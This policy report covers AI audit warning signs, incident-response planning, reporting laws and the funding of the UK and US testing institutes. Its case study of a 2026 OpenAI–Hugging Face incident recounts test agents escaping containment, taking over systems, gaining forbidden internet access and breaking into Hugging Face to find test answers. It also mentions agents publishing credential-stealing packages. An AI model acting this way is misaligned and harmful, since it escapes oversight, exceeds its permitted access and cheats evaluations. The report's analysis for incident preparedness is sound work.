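A government that pays for assurance needs to notice early if the money is producing paperwork. These signs would justify a closer look:

- **Certificates without findings.** When laboratories first tested cryptographic modules, about half had security flaws. If nearly every AI developer passes without having to change anything, the audits are probably too easy.
- **Results just inside the limit.** In Gujarat, suspiciously many pollution readings sat slightly below the legal standard. Scores that cluster just above a pass mark would be a similar warning.
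- **Prices below the cost of the work.** An auditor who charges $50,000 for a moderate audit can't be doing what Brundage and colleagues describe.
- **Convenient scopes.** Audits keep covering the public chatbot and leaving out internal models, or the report doesn't say what the company refused to show.
- **Certificates that outlive the system.** A company advertises an audit of a model it has since replaced or connected to new tools.
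- **Auditor shopping.** Developers change auditors after a critical report, and the replacement finds nothing wrong.
- **Indifferent insurers.** If insurers charge the same premium whatever an audit finds, they probably think it tells them little.

No single sign proves failure, since a very good developer may pass without changes, and an insurer may ignore audits because it has too few claims to learn from. A more direct test is to give two qualified teams the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing this kind of measure, along with regular figures on the number of competent auditors. A government could pay for a few such double audits each year and tell each team about the other only afterwards.

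## Preparing to respond to AI incidents

A developer can pass a good audit and still lose control of a model. When that happens, people in several organisations have to act within hours, often before anyone knows what caused the damage. Governments have to draft legal powers and pay to train analysts beforehand, because nobody can do either in the middle of an emergency.

### The steps of a response

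| Step | Who acts | Authority and information they need | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer or the victim | Records of what agents did, and permission for on-call staff to stop a test | An alarm that reaches a person at any hour |
| Reporting | The developer and the victim | A clear rule on what to report | One contact point and a short form |
| Technical analysis | Both companies, government analysts and outside experts | The records, the victim's evidence and the exact version of the model | Security-cleared analysts, and AI tools that will examine malicious code |
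| Warning others | A government response team | Permission to share facts without naming the source | A current list of contacts at developers, cloud companies and essential services |
| Containment | The developer and hosting companies | A legal power or contract that lets them switch machines off | Shutdown procedures that staff have practised |
| Recovery | The victim and the developer | Evidence that the agent has left nothing behind, and a named person who can approve a restart | Clean backups and manual fallbacks |
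| Learning | Independent investigators | Power to obtain records and interview staff | A duty to preserve evidence |

Containment usually has to start before the analysis is finished, because an agent may still be moving between systems. But switching a machine off can destroy evidence of what the agent did there, so responders need to agree in advance which records to copy first.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

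Computer security had almost none of this on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. Morris apparently didn't intend any damage, but a design mistake made the program infect the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected at the time.

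Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and wrote fixes within about a day, mostly by contacting people they already knew. Distributing the fixes was harder. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the emails explaining what to do. A friend of Morris sent an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping the worm, but it arrived too late because machines along its route were overloaded or disconnected.

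Within weeks, DARPA funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Using an existing institute let DARPA start quickly. The team ran a 24-hour telephone line, put victims in touch with experts, told software makers about flaws and published warnings. It could not inspect or punish anyone. The number of incidents it counted rose from six in 1988 to 132 in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003, after which it stopped publishing the figure because automated attacks had made it meaningless.

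One American team could not serve every network. In October 1989 another worm spread through a network used by NASA, and the affected organisations struggled to coordinate. The following year, response teams founded an international association, FIRST, which now has more than 700 members. Australia set up a national team in 1993 and Japan in 1996, but Britain had no single national team until 2014, and that team later became part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A 2016 European Union law required every member state to have at least one team.

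An AI response team would lack the easy access to evidence that CERT had. Anyone with an infected computer had a copy of the worm to study, whereas the model behind an AI incident and the records of what it did may exist only inside one company.

### What made companies report

Companies reported to CERT because they got practical help and the team kept their names confidential. But CERT also generally kept flaws secret until the software maker had fixed them, and some makers were slow to do so. Frustrated researchers began publishing flaws themselves. In 2000 CERT announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a fix was ready.

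Companies also joined information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where firms in one industry exchange warnings about threats, because the centres offered help and confidentiality. A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up, and the banks opened theirs in 1999. Members pay fees and can submit reports anonymously. Banks had a strong reason to join because criminals who succeed against one bank usually try another.

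Appeals to public duty were less effective. In a 2001 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, only 36 per cent of organisations that had suffered intrusions reported them to law enforcement, and most of the others cited fear of bad publicity. Legal protection was not enough either. In 2015 Congress shielded companies from lawsuits for sharing technical warnings with the government, but the number of warnings shared through the main federal system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, according to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. One large contributor had stopped sending them. Congress let the protection lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025.

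Legal duties worked better when the victims were ordinary people. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. Two years later the data broker ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians about a breach, and after protests from other states it notified about 110,000 more people there.

Aviation has had the most success with reporting near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and survived, but United had warned only its own pilots. The aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting scheme, which pilots distrusted because the same agency could punish them. NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes names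 from reports, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The scheme has since received more than two million reports.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards switched off. The AI agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published afterwards.

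| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to a test in progress, and the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system. They rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July |
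| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt system |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alarm sounds at 12:03 UTC, and staff start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are probably investigating the same incident |
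| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the related models and finds one more version on 29 July |

The agents went from their first foothold on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. It took nine days to find out whose agents they were. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the June alarm also reached staff in good time, and they let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' messages or did not understand what they meant.

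Hugging Face responded well with much less information. Cameron's *The five-day gap* says the company contained the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. Saunders's *AIPolitics 25* cites a Reuters report that the company had called the FBI before OpenAI told it anything. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reported that commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because the questions looked like hacking, so the company used open models. Other victims may not have staff who can do that.

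#### Which steps relied on goodwill

No public body directed the response. The two companies connected their investigations because OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face's evidence had also included the name of an OpenAI server. A response team with a contact at every large developer could have followed that lead as soon as it appeared.

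OpenAI also chose to publish its findings, invite outside reviewers, notify other services whose accounts the agents had used, and shut the models down. OpenAI (2026) said in its updates that it had given Hugging Face access to cyber defence models that it restricts to approved users. All of these steps helped, but a smaller developer, or one facing a more embarrassing incident, might have done less.

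State law probably didn't require a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A report is supposed to start an investigation, but the developer may not know whether the risk is materially higher until after that investigation.

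OpenAI did tell the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The EU duty to report is also uncertain. It covers serious harm to property, which may mean only physical objects, although the European Commission reads the law as including serious cybersecurity breaches. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never sold in Europe, so the clearest link to EU law was the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July during the incident.

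Other incidents suggest that AI companies are inconsistent about voluntary disclosure. In May, OpenAI agents flooded a public library of software written in Ruby with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health site, according to LawAI. The public learned of the Australian incident only in September, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also left their test environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

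### Current plans

#### The UK's National Agentic Security Unit

The £40 million that the Budget gave this unit would pay for about 100 people for three years, assuming each costs £130,000 a year including equipment. Staffing one desk around the clock takes five or six people, so the unit could run a small watch room and still have most of its staff free to investigate.

The unit is probably constrained more by a lack of authority over developers than by money. Professional Security's account of the Budget mentions no new legal powers, and the developers most likely to cause an incident are American. The unit will need agreements with them, and it is best to negotiate these now, while the companies want good relations with the British government.

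Britain is also extending its cyber rules. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had its second reading in January 2026, would make large data centres and IT service companies report incidents within 24 hours, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience*. This would help if an AI agent damaged a data centre. But the data centre's operator may not know what a customer's agents are doing, so AI developers would still need their own duty to report incidents.

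#### American laws and bills

The United States had no federal law on reporting AI incidents in September 2026, and the White House's confidential framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for public reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials presented the final text at a meeting where companies could not copy it, so those involved were relying partly on memory, which is a poor basis for an emergency procedure.

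Several proposals would fill the gap, and most would send reports to the Department of Commerce. The table lists them alongside the rules already in force.

| Law or proposal | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force, with amendments under discussion |
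| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | In force |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report to Commerce within seven days, with Congress told of the worst incidents within 48 hours | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Report to Commerce, with copies for state attorneys general who ask | Introduced in July and since revised |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut models down, with emergency powers for federal officials | Introduced in July |
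| Anthropic's draft bill | Report major incidents to Commerce, and make outside evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Shared privately with members of Congress |

The AI Incident Reporting Act covers the July incident better than state law does. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, its list of reportable incidents includes models that try to evade human oversight, stolen model files and abilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure, even if no one has been hurt. Developers could file a first report and add details later. The seven-day reporting deadline is still far too long for containment, since the July break-in was over within three days.

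The FRONTIER Act aims more broadly to oversee frontier developers. It would create a Commerce official to evaluate incident reports and license outside auditors (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The original bill would have replaced state safety laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, its Democratic co-author was preparing a version that would require more incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican partner had not yet agreed to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

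Two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would go further. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. In the meantime, a new House caucus on AI safety plans to respond rapidly when AI systems fail. It can tell other members what happened but has no power to contain an incident.

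California may act first. Its governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control, and OpenAI now supports expanding the law.

### Mandatory or voluntary, public or confidential

A simple calculation shows why a company might stay silent. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. Hiding the incident would cost $50 million if it came out, but the company puts the chance of that at 30 per cent:

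expected cost of hiding = 0.3 × 50 = $15 million

It therefore saves $5 million on average by hiding the incident. A $20 million fine for hiding it would raise the expected cost of doing so to $21 million, which would make reporting cheaper. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting below $15 million would have the same effect.

The fine needed depends on the chance of discovery. Hugging Face noticed the July attack, but an agent that misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network leaves no outside victim to notice it. If the chance of discovery is only 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $150 million. For such internal incidents, protection for honest reporters and whistleblowers is probably more useful than a bigger fine.

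Opponents of compulsory reporting worry that companies will consult lawyers before seeking help. Laseter warned in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that rules could unintentionally discourage voluntary reports and leave everyone less informed. Then, in November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its testing, and called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit concerns the testing rather than the disclosure, but other developers could still conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents.

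The history of computer security and aviation suggests using both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Developers should be legally required to report serious events, such as a model breaking into another organisation or someone stealing a model, and the requirement should be triggered by things they can observe. The first notice could be a few lines long, since the people who know most are also busy containing the incident. Developers would report near misses voluntarily, with protection from penalties. A body that cannot punish them should run this voluntary channel, as NASA does for pilots. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

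Confidentiality should depend on the audience. Responders need the full details at once, other developers need enough to check their own systems, and the public can wait a little. California's law favours secrecy. The text on Counsel Stack exempts reports from public records requests and provides for only a yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027. LawAI points out that officials may not pass a report to other developers exposed to the same failure, and wants the state to be able to send those developers confidential alerts. A deadline for publishing the main findings, modelled on CERT's 45 days, would prevent them from being kept secret indefinitely.

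### A new body or an existing one

Cyber agencies already have watch rooms, security-cleared staff and contacts across the economy, and an AI incident will often look like an ordinary hack at first. If AI incidents had a separate emergency number, victims would have to work out what kind of attack they faced before asking for help. Hugging Face would not have known which number to call, because it knew an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, or whether a criminal was directing it.

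The argument for a new body is that security specialists may miss what matters in an AI incident. In June, OpenAI's responders traced the alarm correctly but did not treat the agents' behaviour as a reason to stop. OpenAI has since concluded that such incidents need security and alignment experts working together. Governments can combine the two without duplicating everything. The cyber agency would take incident reports, and an AI team would have the right to join any case and call for a shutdown. In Britain this would mean putting the new unit's duty officers in the NCSC's watch room, with AISI's researchers on call.

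*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stronger role for government. Developers would have to make a security case before deploying a frontier system and report incidents to an agency, which would then help change their safety procedures. The agency would thus help put lessons into practice, whereas CERT could only recommend changes. But this role would also make it a regulator, and so poorly suited to receiving confidential reports of near misses.

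#### An information-sharing centre for AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure. Frontier developers had already made a narrower arrangement in March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. The forum is an industry body whose members at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Hugging Face.

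An AI-ISAC would therefore be most useful if it included the organisations that AI agents are likely to hit, such as model-sharing platforms, cloud companies, software library maintainers and hospitals. Fees should be low for small members, because the volunteers who run a software library may hold the first evidence of an incident. The centre would still depend on developers having something to gain from it. Its first service could let victims confidentially submit traces of an attack, which every developer would have to check against its own records within a few hours.

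#### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. AI is not one of them, though some proposals would add it. A designated sector gets a lead federal agency, a council for working with companies and better access to government help, but designation itself imposes few duties. When the government designated election systems in January 2017, some state officials feared a federal takeover. The designation led to an information-sharing centre for election offices, which lost its federal funding in 2025.

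Designation can also trigger duties under other laws. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but officials postponed the detailed rules until May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. A government that wants incident reports from AI developers soon would do better to pass a law that directly requires them to report.

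"AI" is also too broad a category, since it would cover a recipe chatbot as well as a model that runs hospital systems. Britain took a more practical approach in 2024 by designating data centres, which officials can identify and inspect. Governments could add the few platforms and models whose failure would interrupt many essential services. Even that would not have settled the legal question in July, because under the EU law an incident at critical infrastructure counts only if the disruption is serious and irreversible, and Hugging Face recovered.

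### An exercise to run before the next incident

Governments already rehearse their responses to cyberattacks, and in 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies. Tabletop discussions help participants agree on roles, but an unannounced exercise on a holiday weekend would be a better test of response capacity. Participants would have to use the real telephone numbers, legal powers and shutdown controls, on systems set aside for the exercise.

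In this scenario, a developer's test agents escape and use stolen passwords to enter a company that supplies software to hospitals. The supplier notices first but doesn't know whose agents they are. The developer has an alarm that looks like a routine fault and doesn't know about the supplier. The organisers play the hospitals, the press and a foreign government. The July agents gained wide control in under 13 hours, so the time targets for stopping the agents and finding the victim have to be well under that.

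| Task | Target | What happened in 2026 | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to stop the test | 15 minutes after the alarm | In June, staff let it continue | Nobody on call has the authority or the confidence to stop it |
| Stop every related agent | 1 hour | On 19 July, staff began after five and a half hours | Forgotten copies keep running |
| Connect the developer and the victim | 4 hours after either reports | Nine days after the break-in began | Out-of-date contacts, or lawyers who block the exchange of evidence |
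| Tell the government team | 6 hours | No US law clearly required it | Each agency assumes that another is in charge |
| Warn others at risk | 12 hours | OpenAI's public statement came ten days after the break-in began | The warning names the victim, or is too vague to act on |
| Approve a restart | After an independent check | Testing resumed two days after responders found the July compromise | The team that wants to restart also judges whether it is safe |
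| Publish the main findings | 45 days | OpenAI published preliminary findings on 21 July and a full report later | Nobody preserved the records |

The organisers should add complications from real incidents. For example, the supplier's commercial AI model could refuse to examine the malicious code, or a hosting company abroad could ask what law obliges it to switch off a customer's machines. On the second day, someone could find another copy of the model involved in the incident.

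Some participants will miss the targets, and they will hide their failures if poor results threaten their budgets or careers. The organisers should publish the failures without naming individuals, make someone responsible for fixing each one by a set date, and repeat the exercise within six months with different people on duty.

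## Running and sustaining the public institutions

Exercises, test suites and grant schemes depend on public bodies that keep their staff, budgets and access to AI models from one year to the next. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes within days of each other in November 2023. Three years later, the British institute has far more money than the American one and more influence over its own government, although most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

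### Designing a testing institute

A government that wants a body to test models, fund tools and advise ministers must choose a department to house it. A science or commerce ministry can publish results and hire academics fairly easily, but it usually also promotes the AI industry. A security agency has classified information and secure buildings, but prefers to keep its findings secret. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State because Commerce's main mission is economic growth.

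Pay is a problem wherever the institute is housed. The ordinary US civil service scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025, and AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. AI companies can pay several times as much. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested recruiting talented people for temporary "tours of duty". That brings in up-to-date knowledge, but if testers stay for two years on average, a team of 100 has to replace 50 people a year.

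The testers also need access to models before release, preferably with the safeguards switched off, and enough computing time to find out what the models can do. Their legal powers could range from none to a veto over releases, with a right to demand access and publish results in between.

Funding and testing are best kept apart. If an institute pays for a monitoring tool and then tests it, its staff have a reason to conclude they spent the money well. AISI does both. It could give the two jobs to separate teams with different managers, or the government could move the grants to UKRI or ARIA. Moving the grants would remove the conflict, but the funders would lose some of the testers' advice on which ideas are worth funding.

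### AISI and CAISI compared

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Access to models | Voluntary; more than 30 models tested by the end of 2025 | Voluntary; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
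| Power over developers | None | None |
| Publication | Publishes research and many test results | Stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 |
| Leadership | An interim director from September 2025 | No permanent director in November 2026 |

The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million. If that covers the three years from April 2026, it averages £80 million a year, an increase of about a fifth. Spread over four years, it would not be an increase. The October 2026 Budget also funded new bodies to work alongside AISI, such as the National Agentic Security Unit.

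Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, mostly because only Transformer counts the loan. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. Matching that share is a poor target because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

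CAISI has better access to AI models than one would expect from its budget. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI's staff are also highly regarded, and the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano leads its safety work.

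AISI seems to make more use of its access. Transformer reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This isn't conclusive, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately. AISI also has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

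### What more money would buy

IFP costed the tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, and concluded that doing all of them would take at least $84 million a year. The largest item, at $24.6 million, is developing tests and standards. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 including overheads. It adds 10 per cent for other running costs, and then 18 per cent of the result for outside contracts and computing. The number of staff that a budget in millions of dollars would support is therefore roughly:

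staff = budget / (0.35 × 1.1 × 1.18)

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | What Congress has provided in each of the past three years | 22 |
| $20 million | The House bill | 44 |
| $28 million | The president's request for 2027 | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate | 185 |
| $100 million | An amendment to the House bill, since withdrawn | 220 |

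Even $84 million may be too little. IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, which is optimistic given the current pace of AI progress. IFP's formula also leaves less than $6 million for computing.

The $20 million in the House bill is an authorisation, which permits spending but doesn't provide money. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, and the authorisation would cover each year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the need is closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. A House rule against exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee was also an obstacle. Obernolte withdrew another amendment to remove a cap on the number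 of technical experts CAISI can hire, and with that cap in place, extra money might not pay for many more testers.

Funding for 2027 requires a separate spending bill. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the president's request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, although IFP puts the request at $27 million. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

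Congress has not finished the bill. The House committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November. By the end of November, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Another extension at existing levels is most likely, and the White House has suggested one until 31 March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

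The US fiscal year begins in October, so an extension to the end of March would keep CAISI at its old funding rate for half the year. If Congress then granted the full $28 million, CAISI would have about $23 million to spend in six months and would struggle to hire good people that quickly.

### Why money is not enough

In 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders who had the president's attention. CAISI also played only a small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

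An institute that ministers ignore can still inform the public, but CAISI has lost that option too. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed its director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and the next director resigned within months.

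A simple model shows how much authority matters. An institute prevents harm from a dangerous flaw only if it gets to see the model, finds the flaw and persuades someone to act. Suppose the chances of these are 90, 50 and 20 per cent:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

If a bigger budget raised the chance of finding the flaw from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall chance would rise from 9 to about 14 per cent. If the budget stayed the same but the chance that someone acts rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the overall chance would be 36 per cent. Both changes together would bring it to 58 per cent.

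An institute can have authority without a veto. AISI has no power over developers, but decision-makers read its findings. That influence rests partly on personal connections, and a new prime minister could end it. Legislation could make it more durable by giving an institute the right to see frontier models before release and to publish its findings once any security holes are fixed. It could also require ministers to reply to those findings in writing within a set time.

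The Trump administration has instead chosen to bring CAISI closer to the White House. It plans to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that some people expect the change to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and as long as the findings stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the White House is using or suppressing them.

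### The risk of too much power

Some members of Congress want the government to be able to hold back a dangerous model. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts this with the president's executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary reviews and ruled out compulsory licensing.

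Even the voluntary system concentrates considerable power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA helps to set a classified standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order also lets "trusted partners" use new models early, without public criteria for choosing those partners. A government could reward friendly companies with early access and delay the products of a company it disliked. This is plausible, since people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. An agency that both conducts hacking and examines models with their safeguards removed may also be tempted to keep a useful flaw secret.

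The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. One of them is the Software Engineering Institute, the original home of CERT. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would also help, and developers should be able to appeal to a court that can see classified evidence.

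Time limits are harder to get right. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default. A body with legal powers therefore needs a reliable budget even more than an advisory body does.

### What smaller countries can share

On IFP's assumptions, ten countries that each spent $4 million a year could each employ about nine people, too few to cover biology, computer security and AI agents properly. A joint institute with the combined $40 million could employ 88. European countries already fund a shared weather forecasting centre this way, with each member paying according to its national income.

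Countries can most easily share test methods, expensive computing and specialist staff. The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, has run joint tests, including one led by Singapore that checked models' safeguards in ten languages. Each country can contribute what it knows best, such as a local language or a kind of fraud common in its region.

Each country still needs a few people who can read a test report and advise ministers. It also needs its own emergency contacts and the legal power to switch machines off, since neither works well from abroad. Pooling doesn't guarantee access to models. President Trump's request in September 2026 that developers withhold models from British testers showed that even the best-funded foreign institute depends on the US government's consent for access. A group of countries with a large market would still have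 more bargaining power than any of them alone.

### Independence from AI companies

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money for the Alignment Project, which is led by AISI, a body that also tests OpenAI's models. The Biosecurity Lab depends much more on companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic will provide two-thirds of its funding, mostly as credits, if they deliver everything they have promised. This matters even if no company makes a threat, because a manager about to publish a critical report knows which funder might not renew. Credits may also let the supplier see what the researchers ask its models.

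People move between the companies and the institutes too. Leung and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, and an institute that refused to hire from AI companies would rule out many of the people who understand frontier models. The greater danger, for institute staff as for academics who work on audits, is probably that they will favor companies they hope to work for next. A Senate bill to write CAISI into law would widen its hiring powers and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

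Developers can end a voluntary testing agreement, which gives them some influence over the tester. The companies' other promises are no more binding. In the autumn they signed safety principles that Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

There is still a good case for cooperation. A legal order can make a company hand over a model, but testers also need engineers who will explain how it works, supply a version without safeguards and fix what the testers find. A company that expects punishment will answer only the questions it has to. Britain also can't easily compel an American company to hand over a model it hasn't released there. Developers benefit from cooperation too, because government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't.

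A legal right to access could back up the voluntary agreements, for use only when a developer refuses. Each of the other safeguards also has a cost, though for most of them it is small.

| Conflict | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A developer funds the body that tests it | Pay for all testing from public money, and let companies contribute only to a separate research fund | A smaller total budget |
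| The body relies on one company's credits | Use several suppliers, and forbid them to inspect the researchers' queries | More work to set up |
| Testers used to work for the developer | Make them sell their shares, and keep them off their old employer's models for a year or two | Fewer experts for each test |
| Testers hope to work for the developer | Require them to disclose job talks, and move them off its models at once | Some good candidates will stay away |
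| A developer can end an agreement | Publish what it refused to provide, and require several months' notice | Some companies may not sign |

### NSFNET, a planned withdrawal

NSFNET was the main American research network from the mid-1980s to 1995. The National Science Foundation (NSF) built it to connect universities with supercomputer centres, and it became the backbone of the early internet. The programme cost about $200 million between 1986 and 1995, including nearly $58 million for the backbone. Merit, a university consortium, ran the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI, which contributed equipment and lines.

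The NSF restricted its backbone to traffic that supported research and education. Companies could use regional networks, but they needed another way to send ordinary business data across the country. This gave private firms such as PSINet and UUNET a reason to build their own national networks. The restriction therefore helped create the market that later replaced the public network.

In 1993 the NSF invited bids for a new arrangement in which commercial networks would carry the traffic and exchange it at a few shared connection points. It gave the regional networks money to buy service from the commercial networks and reduced the amount each year over four years. The NSF's backbone closed on 30 April 1995, and most users did not notice.

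Competitors had good reason to complain about the terms. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, ANS, to operate the backbone. ANS then created a commercial subsidiary that could sell access to the same network, while its rivals had to build their own. The head of PSINet compared this to giving a federal park to the retailer Kmart. Congress held hearings in 1992, and the NSF's inspector general later criticised how the agency had made and recorded the decision. In 2001 the legal scholars Jay Kesan and Rajiv Shah argued that the NSF had also done too little to make the large networks connect with smaller competitors on fair terms.

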